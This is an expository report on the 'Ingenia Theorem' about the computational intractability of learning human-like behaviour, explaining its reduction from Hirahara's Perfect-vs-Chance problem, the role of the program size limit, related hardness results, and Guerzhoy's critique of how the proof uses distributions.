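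Neural networks that predict text are normally trained to make this divergence small, so their developers already aim at a standard that takes frequencies into account. Van Rooij and colleagues also refer to frequencies when they conclude that AI systems "fail to capture the distribution of human behaviour even approximately", but their formal criterion doesn't measure how closely a system matches that distribution.

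Another familiar standard, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, is that a judge who exchanges written messages with a person and a machine can't reliably tell which is which. A program that only just meets the theorem's requirement would do very badly on this test. If each reply has an independent 12.5% chance of being appropriate, the chance that the first three are all appropriate is about one in 500.

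But a program can also fool a judge and still fail the theorem's test. Cryptographers use pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short secret key into a long string of bits that no efficient program can tell from coin flips. Fortnow proved that if an efficient model fits such strings at least as well as uniform guessing does, the model must be very close to uniform. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions using a secret rule built from such a generator. A program that flips a coin for each new question, and repeats its answer if the question recurs, would be right only half the time, so it would fail the theorem's test. Yet an efficient judge without the key couldn't distinguish its answers from the real ones. A judge who was one of these people could tell the difference by comparing the program's answers with their own, so whether a program is indistinguishable from a human depends on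 what the judge knows.

For cognitive scientists, "human-like" may also mean that the program works the way the mind does. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) uses the vision researcher David Marr's three levels of explanation: which outputs a system produces for which inputs, what procedure it uses to produce them, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. Two programs that alphabetise the same list of names by different procedures agree on the first level but differ on the second. Even on the first level, any limited set of observations fits many input-output rules, only one of which will be right about new cases.

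The theorem's criterion applies only to the first level, where it requires a program to do only slightly better than chance. A program that meets it may have nothing else in common with a mind, and could still be a "decoy" in the paper's terminology.

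## How does the proof go, step by step?

Van Rooij and colleagues prove by contradiction that no efficient learner can meet this low standard on every distribution. They suppose that such a learner exists and use it to build an efficient algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem Hirahara had already shown to be NP-hard. If no efficient algorithm exists for that problem, no such learner exists either. They use Perfect-vs-Chance only as a tool and write that it has "no special connection to human cognition".

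### Perfect-vs-Chance

The input to the problem is a whole number k and a way of sampling from a distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and the label y is a single bit.

**Promise:** one of these two cases applies.

- Perfect case: some efficient program M, no longer than k, always predicts the label, so that Pr_{(x,y) ∼ D} [M(x) = y] = 1.
- Chance case: every program M within that length satisfies Pr_{(x,y) ∼ D} [M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−η)).

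**Question:** which case is it?

Here η is any constant between 0 and 1. The paper calls it δ, but this report uses η to avoid confusion with the unrelated δ(n), the learner's chance of success.

The last term in the chance case is an allowance above one half, which is tiny when η is small. If n = 1,000 and η = 0.1, then n^(1−η) is about 501, and the allowance is about 10⁻¹⁵¹. With η = 0.9 and the same n, the allowance would be 1/4, and the strings would need about ten trillion bits to bring it below one in a million. Hirahara's result holds for every η, so the proof can use a small one.

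The program has to be efficient only in the perfect case. In the chance case, no program of length at most k can predict the label better than chance, however long it runs.

An exhaustive search would settle the question by testing every program of length up to k on k + 50 samples, enough to make it very unlikely that any useless program gets them all right by luck. But the number of programs grows exponentially with k. An efficient learner would replace this search by supplying promising programs, which would then only need to be tested.

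### The algorithm

Suppose, then, that an efficient learner for AI-by-Learning exists. The following algorithm uses it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

1. Treat each string x as a situation and its label y as the behaviour. There are now two possible behaviours, 0 and 1, and chance level is 1/2. Set the size limit K equal to k.
2. Run the learner on samples from D. It returns a program A.
3. Draw fresh samples from D and count how often A(x) = y.
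4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and keep the program with the highest score.
5. If that score is clearly above 1/2, answer "perfect case". Otherwise, answer "chance case".

The samples in step 3 must be fresh because a program could do well on the old ones just by storing some of them.

It also helps that there are only two behaviours, exactly one of which is appropriate, because the label in each sample then shows whether the program's answer was right. In the soup example, by contrast, a guest who says "yes" could equally well have nodded, so a program that nods differs from the sample without being wrong.

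### Why the answer is right

In the perfect case, some program within the size limit predicts every label. Ingenia's task therefore has a solution, so the learner's guarantee applies. With probability at least δ(n), the learner returns a program that is right at least 1/2 + ε(n) of the time. This program may be far from perfect. If the algorithm runs the learner often enough, at least one of the returned programs will almost certainly beat chance by the required margin, and careful testing will identify it.

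In the chance case there is no good program to find, so the learner's guarantee doesn't apply. The learner might return a useless program or one that is too long, or it might never stop. The algorithm can therefore stop the learner once its guaranteed running time is up and throw away any program longer than k. The promise covers every remaining program, so each is right at most half the time, plus the tiny allowance, and the best score stays close to 1/2 whatever the learner does.

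This is how the proof can work with such a low accuracy threshold. If the algorithm finds a program that is right 51% of the time, some other program must be right 100% of the time, even though the algorithm hasn't found it. This wouldn't normally follow, and it does here only because the promise rules out every distribution on which the best short program is merely fairly good.

The inference also requires ε(n) to be larger than the allowance in the chance case, which is eventually true of any non-negligible margin. At n = 1,000, a margin of 1/n² is one in a million, far larger than 10⁻¹⁵¹.

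### How many runs and tests?

If δ(n) and ε(n) are both 0.01, then in the perfect case each run of the learner has at least a 1% chance of returning a program that is right at least 51% of the time.

The chance that all R runs fail is at most 0.99^R. This falls below 1% at R = 459, so 460 runs are enough.

The algorithm also has to tell a program that is right 51% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time. A natural pass mark is halfway between them, at 50.5%. For a program to end up on the wrong side, its test score has to be off by at least half a percentage point. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often this happens. In N independent tests, the chance that the score is too high by t or more is at most

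exp(−2Nt²),

and the same bound holds for scores that are too low. With t = 0.005 and N = 230,000, the bound is exp(−11.5), or about one in 100,000.

In the chance case, the algorithm goes wrong if any of the 460 programs passes by luck. The chance of this is at most 460 times one in 100,000, which is less than half a percent. In the perfect case, the algorithm goes wrong only if all the runs fail or a good program fails its test by bad luck, and the total chance of this is just under 1%. Both are well below the one-in-three chance of error that BPP allows.

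The algorithm needs this many tests because it keeps the best of many programs. Suppose each of the 460 programs is right exactly half the time. With 10,000 tests each, the luckiest would typically score about 51.5%, and the algorithm would wrongly report a perfect program. With 230,000 tests each, the luckiest would typically score about 50.3%, which is below the pass mark.

The same calculation works for much smaller margins. The number of runs grows in proportion to 1/δ(n), and the number of tests per run roughly in proportion to 1/ε(n)². If δ(n) and ε(n) are both 1/n² and n = 1,000, the algorithm needs about 4.6 million runs and about 40 trillion tests per run. At a billion tests a second, all the runs together would take nearly 6,000 years.

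That doesn't matter for the proof, because both counts are polynomial in n as long as δ(n) and ε(n) are non-negligible. In this example the product of the two counts grows slightly faster than n⁶, so doubling the string length multiplies the work by a little more than 64.

### The step that needs every distribution

In step 2, the algorithm gives the learner samples from the distribution in the Perfect-vs-Chance instance. The learner must therefore work on any distribution that such an instance can contain. Guerzhoy quotes the paper's appendix as requiring a learner that succeeds "regardless of the distribution".

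Suppose instead that Ingenia had a learner that worked only on the human distribution. In the chance case the algorithm would still be right, since no learner can produce a good program there. But in the perfect case the learner might return only useless programs, even though a perfect one exists. The best score would then stay near 50%, and the algorithm would wrongly answer "chance case". Such a learner wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence wouldn't contradict Hirahara's proof.

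Guerzhoy objects to the demand for success on every distribution, but he accepts that the proof can go through with it.

### What exactly follows

The full theorem is that no randomised polynomial-time learner meets the AI-by-Learning standard on every samplable distribution unless NP is contained in BPP.

The standard has to be read as applying only when a suitable program exists within the size limit K. Otherwise the theorem would be trivially true, since one could set K so low that no program fits and no learner, fast or slow, could succeed. The proof doesn't depend on this, because it uses the learner's guarantee only in the perfect case, where the promise ensures that a suitable program exists.

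Hirahara gives a quick randomised translation from any problem in NP to Perfect-vs-Chance. For 3-SAT, it turns a formula into an instance that includes a circuit for turning random bits into samples. A computer can use this circuit to generate all the data by flipping coins, which is why the theorem already holds for samplable distributions. Apart from a small risk of error, the instance is the perfect case if the formula has a solution and the chance case if it doesn't. The algorithm above then determines which case it is, and so whether the formula has a solution. An efficient learner would therefore yield an efficient randomised algorithm for 3-SAT and every other problem in NP, which would put NP inside BPP.

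All of these algorithms use randomness. Hirahara's translation makes random choices, the learner sees random samples and may fail, and the tests can give wrong results. So an efficient learner would put NP inside BPP, but it wouldn't directly show that P = NP, where P is the class of decision problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve without randomness.

The assumption that NP is not contained in BPP is formally stronger than P ≠ NP. A deterministic algorithm is a randomised algorithm that uses no randomness, so P is contained in BPP, and if NP is not contained in BPP, it is not contained in P either. Nobody has proved the converse. P and NP might differ even though every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, and in that case the theorem would rule out nothing. Complexity theorists generally conjecture that P = BPP, which would make the two assumptions equivalent.

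Van Rooij and colleagues are less guarded when they discuss the implications. They write that "no tractable method exists or can exist" for Ingenia's problem. This goes further than the theorem, which is conditional.

The theorem shows that each efficient learner fails on some distributions. Those distributions may differ between learners, so the theorem doesn't show that all efficient learners fail on the same one.

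Using several learners together doesn't get around this. Suppose Ingenia runs ten efficient learners, tests the programs they return and keeps the best. This procedure is itself an efficient learner, so the theorem applies to it, and there must be distributions on which all ten fail. But the argument can't cover every possible learner at once. If a single program suits some distribution at every length n, a learner with that program built in succeeds on that distribution without looking at any data.

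### Is the reduction valid?

The reduction is sound for the problem in this form, and fairly routine. Hirahara remarked in 2022 that deciding whether a good short program exists is no harder than finding one, provided that programs can be evaluated in polynomial time. From this he concluded that a version of PAC learning for efficient programs is NP-hard. The Ingenia Theorem is close to that corollary, and van Rooij and colleagues mainly add the interpretation in terms of human behaviour.

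Hirahara's proviso about evaluation matters for step 3. Van Rooij and colleagues reason in their proof sketch that testing A takes polynomial time because it only involves running A and counting. This is true only if A is fast. In their model, Ingenia can restrict the language to fast programs but doesn't have to, and without the restriction a single test could take exponentially long. The proof therefore covers learners that return fast programs. This limit weakens the argument only slightly, because a program that took years to respond to a remark would hardly count as human-like.

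The number of possible behaviours is easier to deal with. Step 1 uses only two, but the proof can be adapted to a larger fixed set. With nine-bit behaviours, for example, we can put the label in the first bit and fill the other eight with coin flips. A behaviour then counts as appropriate if it begins with the right label. This holds for 256 of the 512 behaviours, so chance level is still 1/2. The first bit of a program's answer serves as its prediction of the label. The programs become a few bits longer, but Hirahara's theorem allows this, because in his version of the chance case the bound also holds for programs that are longer than k by a factor that grows slowly with n.

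The choice of language is a bigger problem. The proof sets K = k, which assumes that the perfect program fits within the limit when Ingenia writes it in the chosen language. This assumption is fine for any general-purpose programming language, because translating from one to another adds only a fixed number of bits.

But the paper also allows languages that can express only logic circuits, feedforward neural networks or finite state machines. As Hirahara notes, programs can represent functions more succinctly than circuits can. For example, a program can express the rule "output 1 if an odd number of the odd-numbered places hold a 1" in a line or two, however long the string is. For strings of 1,000 bits, a circuit of two-input gates needs at least 499 gates to connect the 500 places that affect the output.

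So in the perfect case there may be a perfect program of length k but no circuit of that length that does even slightly better than chance. Ingenia then has no guarantee about what the learner returns, and the algorithm may give the wrong answer. Raising K until the circuit fits doesn't fix this step, because the learner could then return circuits that may be too long for the chance case to rule out. Hirahara proves a separate hardness result for circuits, but the size of those circuits grows exponentially with n, and the result rules out only advantages over chance above n^(−ε) for one fixed constant ε.

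Van Rooij and colleagues don't discuss this difficulty in their proof sketch. The difficulty disappears if the language can express any computation, a stronger assumption that they say they would consider justified. If the language is limited to circuits or feedforward networks, the theorem needs an argument that is missing from the sketch.

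## Why is the problem behind the proof hard?

All the hardness in the Ingenia Theorem comes from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that Shuichi Hirahara of Japan's National Institute of Informatics proved NP-hard in 2022. In the hard cases his proof constructs, an efficient learner can easily find a rule that predicts every label, but it is difficult to tell whether a much shorter program would also predict them all. The problem in the 2024 paper is therefore hard because of the size limit K.

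### The theorem and the question it answered

The input to Hirahara's problem is a size limit s and a distribution over pairs (x, b), where x is a string of n bits and b is a single bit. The theorem says that it is NP-hard, under randomised polynomial-time reductions, to tell two cases apart:

- Yes: some polynomial-time program M of length s satisfies Pr[M(x) = b] = 1. This program also computes a linear function over GF(2), the arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0.
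- No: every program M of length at most s·n^ε satisfies Pr[M(x) = b] ≤ 1/2 + 2^(−n^(1−η)).

These are the perfect case and the chance case. As before, η is any constant between 0 and 1. The exponent ε is 1/(log log n)^O(1), where O(1) is a constant that the theorem does not specify.

The two cases are separated by a factor of n^ε. This factor eventually outgrows every power of log n, but it grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.01. If the unspecified constant were 2, with logarithms to base 2, the gap for strings of a million bits would be about 2.1. The No case would cover programs up to roughly twice the size limit and leave open what longer programs can do.

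The theorem answered a question that the computer scientist Ker-I Ko had raised about thirty years earlier. Ko defined a problem called MINLT, whose input is a list of labelled strings, a time limit t and a size limit s. The task is to decide whether some program of length at most s gives every string its correct label within t steps. Ko asked about programs because no other notation for functions is appreciably more compact.

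Ko thought the complexity of MINLT "appears very difficult to classify precisely", and gave a formal reason. A proof "relativizes" if it still works when every algorithm in it can use the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions in one step. Most proofs in complexity theory relativize, but Ko showed that no relativizing proof can establish that MINLT is NP-hard, because some oracles make MINLT easy while some problems in NP remain hard. Hirahara's proof is one of the few that don't relativize.

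Drawing slightly more than s samples is enough to turn Hirahara's problem into MINLT. It is then very unlikely that any useless program fits all the samples, as in the exhaustive search for Perfect-vs-Chance.

### Finding a linear rule is easy

A linear function over GF(2) adds up the bits at certain places. It outputs 1 if an odd number of those places hold a 1, so computer scientists also call it a parity. For four-bit strings, such a rule has four coefficients, w₁ to w₄, each of which is 1 if its place counts and 0 if it doesn't. Every sample gives an equation:

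| String | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | w₁ + w₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | w₂ + w₃ = 1 |
| 0011 | 0 | w₃ + w₄ = 0 |
| 0111 | 0 | w₂ + w₃ + w₄ = 0 |

Adding the second and fourth equations cancels w₂ and w₃ and leaves w₄ = 1. The third equation then gives w₃ = 1, the second gives w₂ = 0, and the first gives w₁ = 1. So the hidden rule is the parity of the first, third and fourth places.

This method is Gaussian elimination, which many people learn at school for ordinary simultaneous equations. It takes roughly n³ steps, so strings of 1,000 bits need about a billion, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The learner never has to go through all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ linear rules on such strings.

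Without the fourth sample, two rules fit the remaining three: the parity of places 1, 3 and 4, and the bit at place 2 alone. Elimination finds both, and the second is clearly simpler. But with strings of 1,000 bits, elimination might leave 500 coefficients undetermined, and then 2⁵⁰⁰ rules would fit all the samples. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding the one with the shortest description.

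Writing down a linear rule on n bits normally takes n bits, one for each coefficient. A few rules, such as the parity of the bits in odd-numbered positions, can be described by a much shorter program. Most rules have no such program, because there are 2ⁿ linear rules and far fewer short programs.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes learning and compression as two ways of asking whether data have a concise explanation. The two usually go together, but here Gaussian elimination produces a rule that predicts well without finding the most concise one. Hirahara says of his own theorem that finding a rule that agrees with the samples is easy by elimination, and that the NP-hard part is deciding whether a small program can express such a rule.

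### How the proof hides a short rule

The proof starts from a more general version of the guard puzzle. With four rooms in a row, the guards watch every door if the formula

(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (x₃ or x₄)

is true, where xᵢ means that room i has a guard. Hirahara allows any formula built from "and" and "or", and asks whether it can be made true with at most θ guards. Earlier researchers had proved that this is NP-hard even if the only alternative is that one needs many times θ guards. The gap n^ε in Hirahara's theorem comes from theirs.

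The next tool is secret sharing, a way of splitting a secret bit b among several parties so that only certain groups can recover it. For the four rooms, choose bits r₁ and r₂ at random, then choose r₃ so that r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = b. Give r₁ to the two rooms joined by the first door, r₂ to the two joined by the second, and r₃ to the two joined by the third. Rooms 2 and 3 together hold all three bits, which add up to b. Rooms 1 and 4 hold only r₁ and r₃, which give no information about b. A group of rooms can recover the secret exactly when guards in those rooms would watch every door.

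Hirahara then encrypts the shares. Each room i has a random key fᵢ of λ bits, reused in every sample. To hide one bit of a share, the reduction draws a fresh random string z of λ bits, takes the parity of z at the places where the key has a 1, and adds this parity to the bit. With the key 1011 and z = 0110, for example, the parity is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so a bit of 0 appears as 1. The string x in the sample contains every z and every masked bit, and its label is the secret b.

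Anyone who has a room's key can recompute the parity and remove the mask. Without the key, the masked bit looks random. The strings and their parities come from a pseudorandom generator, which Hirahara uses as a one-time encryption scheme.

Suppose first that θ guards are enough. A program can then store the keys of their θ rooms, unmask those rooms' shares and add them to get b. The program is about θλ bits long and predicts every label. Since it only adds bits, it computes a linear function.

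If many more guards are needed, Hirahara has to show that no program of about that length does better than chance. He uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Random keys are almost impossible to compress, because there are fewer than 2^(λ−20) programs shorter than λ − 20 bits, and the chance that one of them prints a given random key is less than one in a million. A program therefore needs about λ bits for each key it contains.

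A program can contain a key without storing it openly, so Hirahara says that a program "knows" a key if, given the program, a few extra bits are enough to print the key. A program of length L can know at most about L/λ keys. If a program can distinguish a room's masked bits from coin flips, one can use it to reconstruct that room's key from a few extra bits, so the program knows that key. A program that is too short can therefore read only the shares of a group that cannot recover b, and it can predict the label no better than a random guess.

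This argument counts information and doesn't depend on running time, so the No case also covers programs that can run for any length of time. It also explains why the reduction is randomised. If a deterministic procedure produced the keys from the formula, a program could store the formula and run the same procedure to recover every key. For a related problem about circuits, *Regularization of Low Error PCPs and an Application to MCSP* (Hirahara and Moshkovitz, 2023) points out that a deterministic reduction would itself settle major open questions in complexity theory.

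### How small K has to be

In the No case, the labels are unpredictable only for short programs. Guards in every room would watch every door, so a program that stores all the keys can always recover the secret. A perfect linear rule therefore exists in both cases, and Gaussian elimination finds one that predicts almost perfectly. If Ingenia can use a program slightly longer than n bits, which is enough for the coefficients and a few lines of code, every instance in this construction becomes easy.

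The lengths in Hirahara's proof confirm this. With r rooms, keys of λ bits and shares of q bits, a string x has r(λ + 1)q bits. The short program in the Yes case has about θλ bits, where θ is the number of guards and is at most r. With 1,000 rooms, 100 guards, keys of ten million bits and shares of one bit, x has about ten billion bits and the program about one billion. Longer shares make x longer but hardly affect the program. A program containing all 1,000 keys is at most slightly longer than x, so the No case can't rule out programs longer than that.

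In AI-by-Learning, x is a situation. In the hard instances that the Ingenia Theorem takes from this proof, the program must therefore be shorter than the description of a single situation it has to respond to.

Van Rooij and colleagues treat buying more memory as a new instance with a larger K, but the new instance isn't necessarily hard. In Hirahara's construction, K can grow only if the situations grow too, and K is always smaller than their length. If an engineer buys more memory while the situations stay the same, the proof soon no longer applies.

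Real models are far outside this range if a situation is a piece of text. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released two months before the 2024 paper came out, has 405 billion parameters, or about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits per parameter. Its longest input is about 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 2.2 million bits at 17 bits per token. The model is nearly three million times as long as the longest situation it can process, and would have to fit into 280 kilobytes to be shorter.

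K could be smaller than n if the situation were described in more detail. If the description includes everything a person has seen in the past year, recorded as video at a million bits per second of waking life, it has about 2 × 10¹³ bits, three times as many as the model. But a small K isn't enough to make an instance hard, since the short rule must also be as hard to find from the data as it is in Hirahara's instances. It's also unclear why an engineer who wants human-like behaviour should care whether the program is the shortest possible.

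In Hirahara's second theorem, s is exponential in n, so the programs are much longer than the situations. The situations are short enough for a computer to list them all, and a learner with no size limit could memorise an answer for each one. This would take time exponential in n but polynomial in the size of the input, which is a complete table. The size limit again prevents this easy solution.

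This is consistent with the Ingenia Theorem, which is that no efficient learner succeeds for every K and every distribution. Small values of K are enough to establish that. Learning may still be hard when K is large. Gaussian elimination works on Hirahara's data because they have a linear rule. Other data may have no rule that can be found as quickly, but the proof provides no evidence about them.

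### Why nobody has removed the limit

Learning theorists call learning "proper" if the learner must answer with the same kind of rule that produced the data, and "improper" if it may answer with any efficient program. Without a tight size limit, AI-by-Learning would be an improper learning problem. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) write in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* that improper PAC learning is probably NP-hard too, but that an unconditional proof is "currently out of reach".

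Hirahara recounts a known obstacle. In 2008, Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed that no nonadaptive reduction can prove improper PAC learning NP-hard unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. A reduction is nonadaptive if it fixes all its queries to the learner before receiving any answers. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, and most theorists don't expect its levels to merge. Hirahara's own reduction makes only one query, so it is nonadaptive, the kind that the 2008 result rules out for improper learning.

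The three also proved that if improper learning is NP-hard, then one-way functions must exist whenever NP problems are hard on typical inputs, and not only on the worst ones. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Whether hardness on typical inputs implies that they exist is a long-standing open question, so a proof that learning is NP-hard without a size limit would also answer that question.

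Hirahara's method needs a limit on the learned program's length because his No case covers programs with unlimited time, and such a program could store all the keys if it were long enough. A proof without this limit would have to rely on the requirement that the learned program be fast, which his argument does not. He shows that even widening the gap from n^ε to 1.01n would settle another famous question, whether NP can be hard in the worst case but easy on average. A gap of that size would allow programs long enough to store about s whole samples.

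*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, the 2025 paper on learning a subclass of circuits, avoids the barrier by restricting how many samples the learner may use. This restriction doesn't help the Ingenia Theorem much, because Ingenia can draw as many samples as time allows.

### Results since 2022

The best improvement to the gap comes from Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*. They measure the gap against the distribution's "advice complexity" ℓ, roughly the number of bits of help a sampler with unlimited time needs for each sample. If the labels come from a completely random table, for example, one bit, the label, is enough. For every sufficiently large ℓ, they prove NP-hardness with a gap of ℓ^(1−o(1)), only slightly less than ℓ.

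They also show that the method can hardly be extended. If the underlying guard-like problem were NP-hard at a gap of some constant times ℓ, NP would be contained in a class called coAM, which theorists consider very unlikely. From that gap upward, the learning problem is hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist. The size limit therefore stays, and if it were loosened much further, the problem's hardness would depend on cryptographic assumptions instead of NP-hardness.

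Other recent work concerns the Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP). The input is the complete table of a function's outputs and a number s, and the question is whether a circuit of size s computes the function. Leonid Levin, one of the founders of the theory of NP-completeness, delayed publishing his results in the early 1970s because he hoped to include this problem. Hirahara's second theorem covers a version in which some entries of the table are blank. The full problem is still open, although Goldberg and colleagues report that Hirahara and Rahul Ilango made progress in 2025. Hirahara and Ilango proved, under several strong assumptions, that even approximating the smallest circuit size within a constant factor is NP-hard, using reductions that take slightly more than polynomial time. But MCSP includes a size limit, so proving it hard can't show that learning without a size limit is hard.

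Halley Goldberg and Valentine Kabanets also proved in 2025, without assumptions, that a version of Perfect-vs-Chance for logic circuits is NP-hard with a constant gap. Their version keeps a tight limit on the circuits' size. For languages that can express only circuits, the result may supply the argument missing from van Rooij and colleagues' proof, depending on how small an advantage over chance it excludes.

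With Mandar Juvekar, they came much closer to removing the limit in June 2026. In their Yes case, a circuit of size s gets every label right. In their No case, no circuit of subexponential size does noticeably better than chance, so the learner fails even if it is allowed to return a circuit far larger than s. The distribution must also give every n-bit string a nonzero chance of appearing.

Goldberg and colleagues need two unproven assumptions for their result. One is that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from, which is called indistinguishability obfuscation. The other is that no single system for proving logical formulas has proofs nearly as short as those in every other system. Because of the second assumption, they can show that a suitable reduction exists but can't write one down.

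Their reduction also has to differ from ordinary ones. In the toy reduction from guards to rules, one could read the guards' positions off the learned rule. Under the same two assumptions, Goldberg and colleagues prove that no efficient reduction to their learning problem lets one recover a solution to the original problem in this way. Mazor and Pass (2026) had proved a similar result for versions of MCSP with a gap, in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*.

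The dependence on a tight size limit can be removed, but only by assuming much more than that NP is not contained in BPP. The two assumptions imply that one-way functions exist, and researchers knew that cryptographic assumptions imply that improper learning is hard long before anyone connected it with NP-hardness.

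## Is the proof about human behaviour or about any data at all?

Even without the size limit, the Ingenia Theorem would still be about learners that must handle every samplable distribution, while Dr. Ingenia wants to learn from only the human one. Guerzhoy based his critique, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, on this difference. He posted it in November 2024, about six weeks after the paper came out, and published it in the same journal, *Computational Brain & Behavior*, in 2026. His main complaint is that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for two different things.

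### Two meanings of D

Van Rooij and colleagues first use D when they introduce Dr. Ingenia's task, and again when they sketch the proof. In paraphrase, the two passages compare like this:

| | Introducing the task | Proving the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What D is | The behaviours that people may show in different situations | The distribution in an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance |
| What produces it | One person's mind, or the minds of a finite group | Any source of labelled strings |
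| A situation | Something a person might face, encoded in bits | Any string of n bits |
| A behaviour | Something a person might do | A label, 0 or 1 |
| What the learner must do | Find a program that behaves approximately as people do | Find a program that beats chance, whichever instance it gets |

The formal model refers to people only in describing the members of B_s as "appropriate (i.e. human-like)" behaviours. The proof does not use this description. Its behaviours are 0 and 1, and the appropriate one is whichever label the sample has.

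Guerzhoy points out that the argument depends on both meanings of D at once. Reusing the letter would otherwise be harmless, since mathematicians often define a problem for any distribution and then apply their result to a particular one. The proof works if D can be anything, but AI-by-Learning is then the general problem of learning a function from examples, and its name is misleading. The name is fair if D is the human distribution, but then nobody has shown that a method for learning human behaviour would solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

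The theorem allows different learners to fail on different distributions, but the conclusion about AI requires every efficient learner to fail on the distribution of human behaviour. Even if no efficient learner succeeds on every distribution, one could still succeed on that one.

Guerzhoy also argues that the human distribution is far from arbitrary. For example, situations that are photographs have the layered structure of natural images, and behaviours that are chess moves depend on the rules of chess. An engineer can therefore rule out many distributions before drawing any samples.

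But structure alone doesn't make data easy to learn. In the perfect case of Hirahara's hard distributions, a short linear rule predicts every label, yet a learner may not be able to find it quickly. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have settled whether a learner can do so for human behaviour, and he says he hasn't proved the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

He is harsher about the general version of the theorem, which he says implies only that some functions can't be learned, as has been well known since Valiant's 1984 paper. This undersells the result a little. Valiant's evidence came from cryptography, whereas the Ingenia Theorem, which is based on work from 2022, assumes only that NP is not contained in BPP. But like Valiant's result, it is not specifically about people.

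### The same proof for pictures

Guerzhoy observes that one could replace AGI with ImageNet classification throughout the paper's proofs without changing their mathematical structure. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. In its best-known version, a program assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, such as a breed of dog.

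Suppose the situation is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, or about 1.2 million bits in total, and the behaviour is its category, encoded in ten bits. Dr. Ingenia samples labelled photographs and looks for a program that names the right category slightly more often than chance, which is about 0.1%. By the same argument, if an efficient learner could find such a program, we could use that learner to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is NP-hard, so no efficient method could learn to classify ImageNet photographs.

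Yet in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on 1.2 million of these photographs, and its first guess was right about 60% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues cite this network in their paper as an example of how large AI models can be.

A learner can efficiently learn to tell bright images from dark ones, whatever the size of the images. Suppose an image has n pixels, each black or white, and counts as bright if more than half are white. The learner can count the white pixels in each sample, try every possible cut-off between dark and bright, and keep the one that fits best. For 999 pixels there are only 1,000 cut-offs to try. The work stays polynomial as n grows, and the program the learner returns is very short, so it also meets the size limit. A defender could object that the photographs have a fixed size, while the theorem is about situations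 that grow without limit, but that objection doesn't apply to this simpler example.

The argument fails if we replace human behaviour with bright and dark images. Given the encrypted strings from Hirahara's construction, this learner will return a program that counts 1s and compares the total with some cut-off. The total contains almost no information about the hidden label, so the program scores about 50% whether or not a perfect program exists. The learner therefore doesn't help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and its success with images doesn't contradict Hirahara's result.

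Guerzhoy presents the ImageNet argument as another way to see that the proof is incorrect. The proof is incorrect as an argument about people, but the theorem about learners that must handle every distribution is unaffected. The theorem's proof uses no facts about people, so the theorem alone can't support a conclusion about them.

### Easy cases of a hard problem

A problem that is hard in general can still be easy in certain cases. For example, 3-SAT is NP-hard, but 2-SAT, which allows at most two variables per clause, can be solved in polynomial time.

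Take the formula

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃).

Suppose x₂ is false. The first clause then forces x₁ to be true, and the second forces x₂ to be true, a contradiction. So x₂ must be true. The third clause then forces x₃ to be true, and the formula holds whatever x₁ is.

In a clause with two variables, ruling out one option settles the other. Each guess therefore sets off a chain of forced choices that either reaches a contradiction or ends without one, and a program never needs more than two guesses per variable. If a clause has three variables, ruling out one option still leaves two to choose between, and the combinations of these choices multiply from clause to clause.

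Human behaviour might be an easy case of a hard learning problem, just as 2-SAT, where each clause has two variables, can be solved quickly even though 3-SAT is NP-hard. The comparison doesn't show that it is, because nobody has identified a feature of the human distribution and proved that it makes learning easy, as has been done for the two-variable clauses in 2-SAT.

### Is Ingenia's problem easier than the real one?

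The difference between the two meanings of D also affects van Rooij and colleagues' claim of a lower bound, which holds only if Ingenia's problem is no harder than the real one. Their idealisations make Ingenia's problem easier, but they also require a learner that succeeds on every distribution, which no real engineer needs.

Suppose one exam asks for a correct sentence in every human language, and another asks for a good essay in French. The first sets a lower standard for each language, but someone who fails it may still write excellent French. The exams are hard in different ways, so the difficulty of one isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of the other.

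A lower bound for the real task requires a proof that anyone who could do it could also solve the formal problem. Suppose an engineer had a learner that could turn messy text from the internet into a program that converses just as people do. It would have coped with worse data than Ingenia's and met a much higher standard. But it might still be useless on Hirahara's encrypted strings, and then it wouldn't solve AI-by-Learning.

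The proof lets Ingenia use any method, present or future, but the demand for success on every distribution removes much of that freedom. Ingenia can use a method designed for human data, but the theorem only counts it as a solution if it also works on data that have nothing to do with people. Real engineers face further difficulties, such as not knowing what situation prompted a piece of text. These make the real task harder, but a method that overcame them for human data still wouldn't necessarily work on all data.

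### The case for the authors

The theorem holds even when D is restricted to samplable distributions, which makes it more relevant to people. If minds are computers that work in feasible time, as van Rooij believes, then an efficient program could in principle produce human behaviour. If such a program could also generate the situations, the human distribution is one that the theorem covers.

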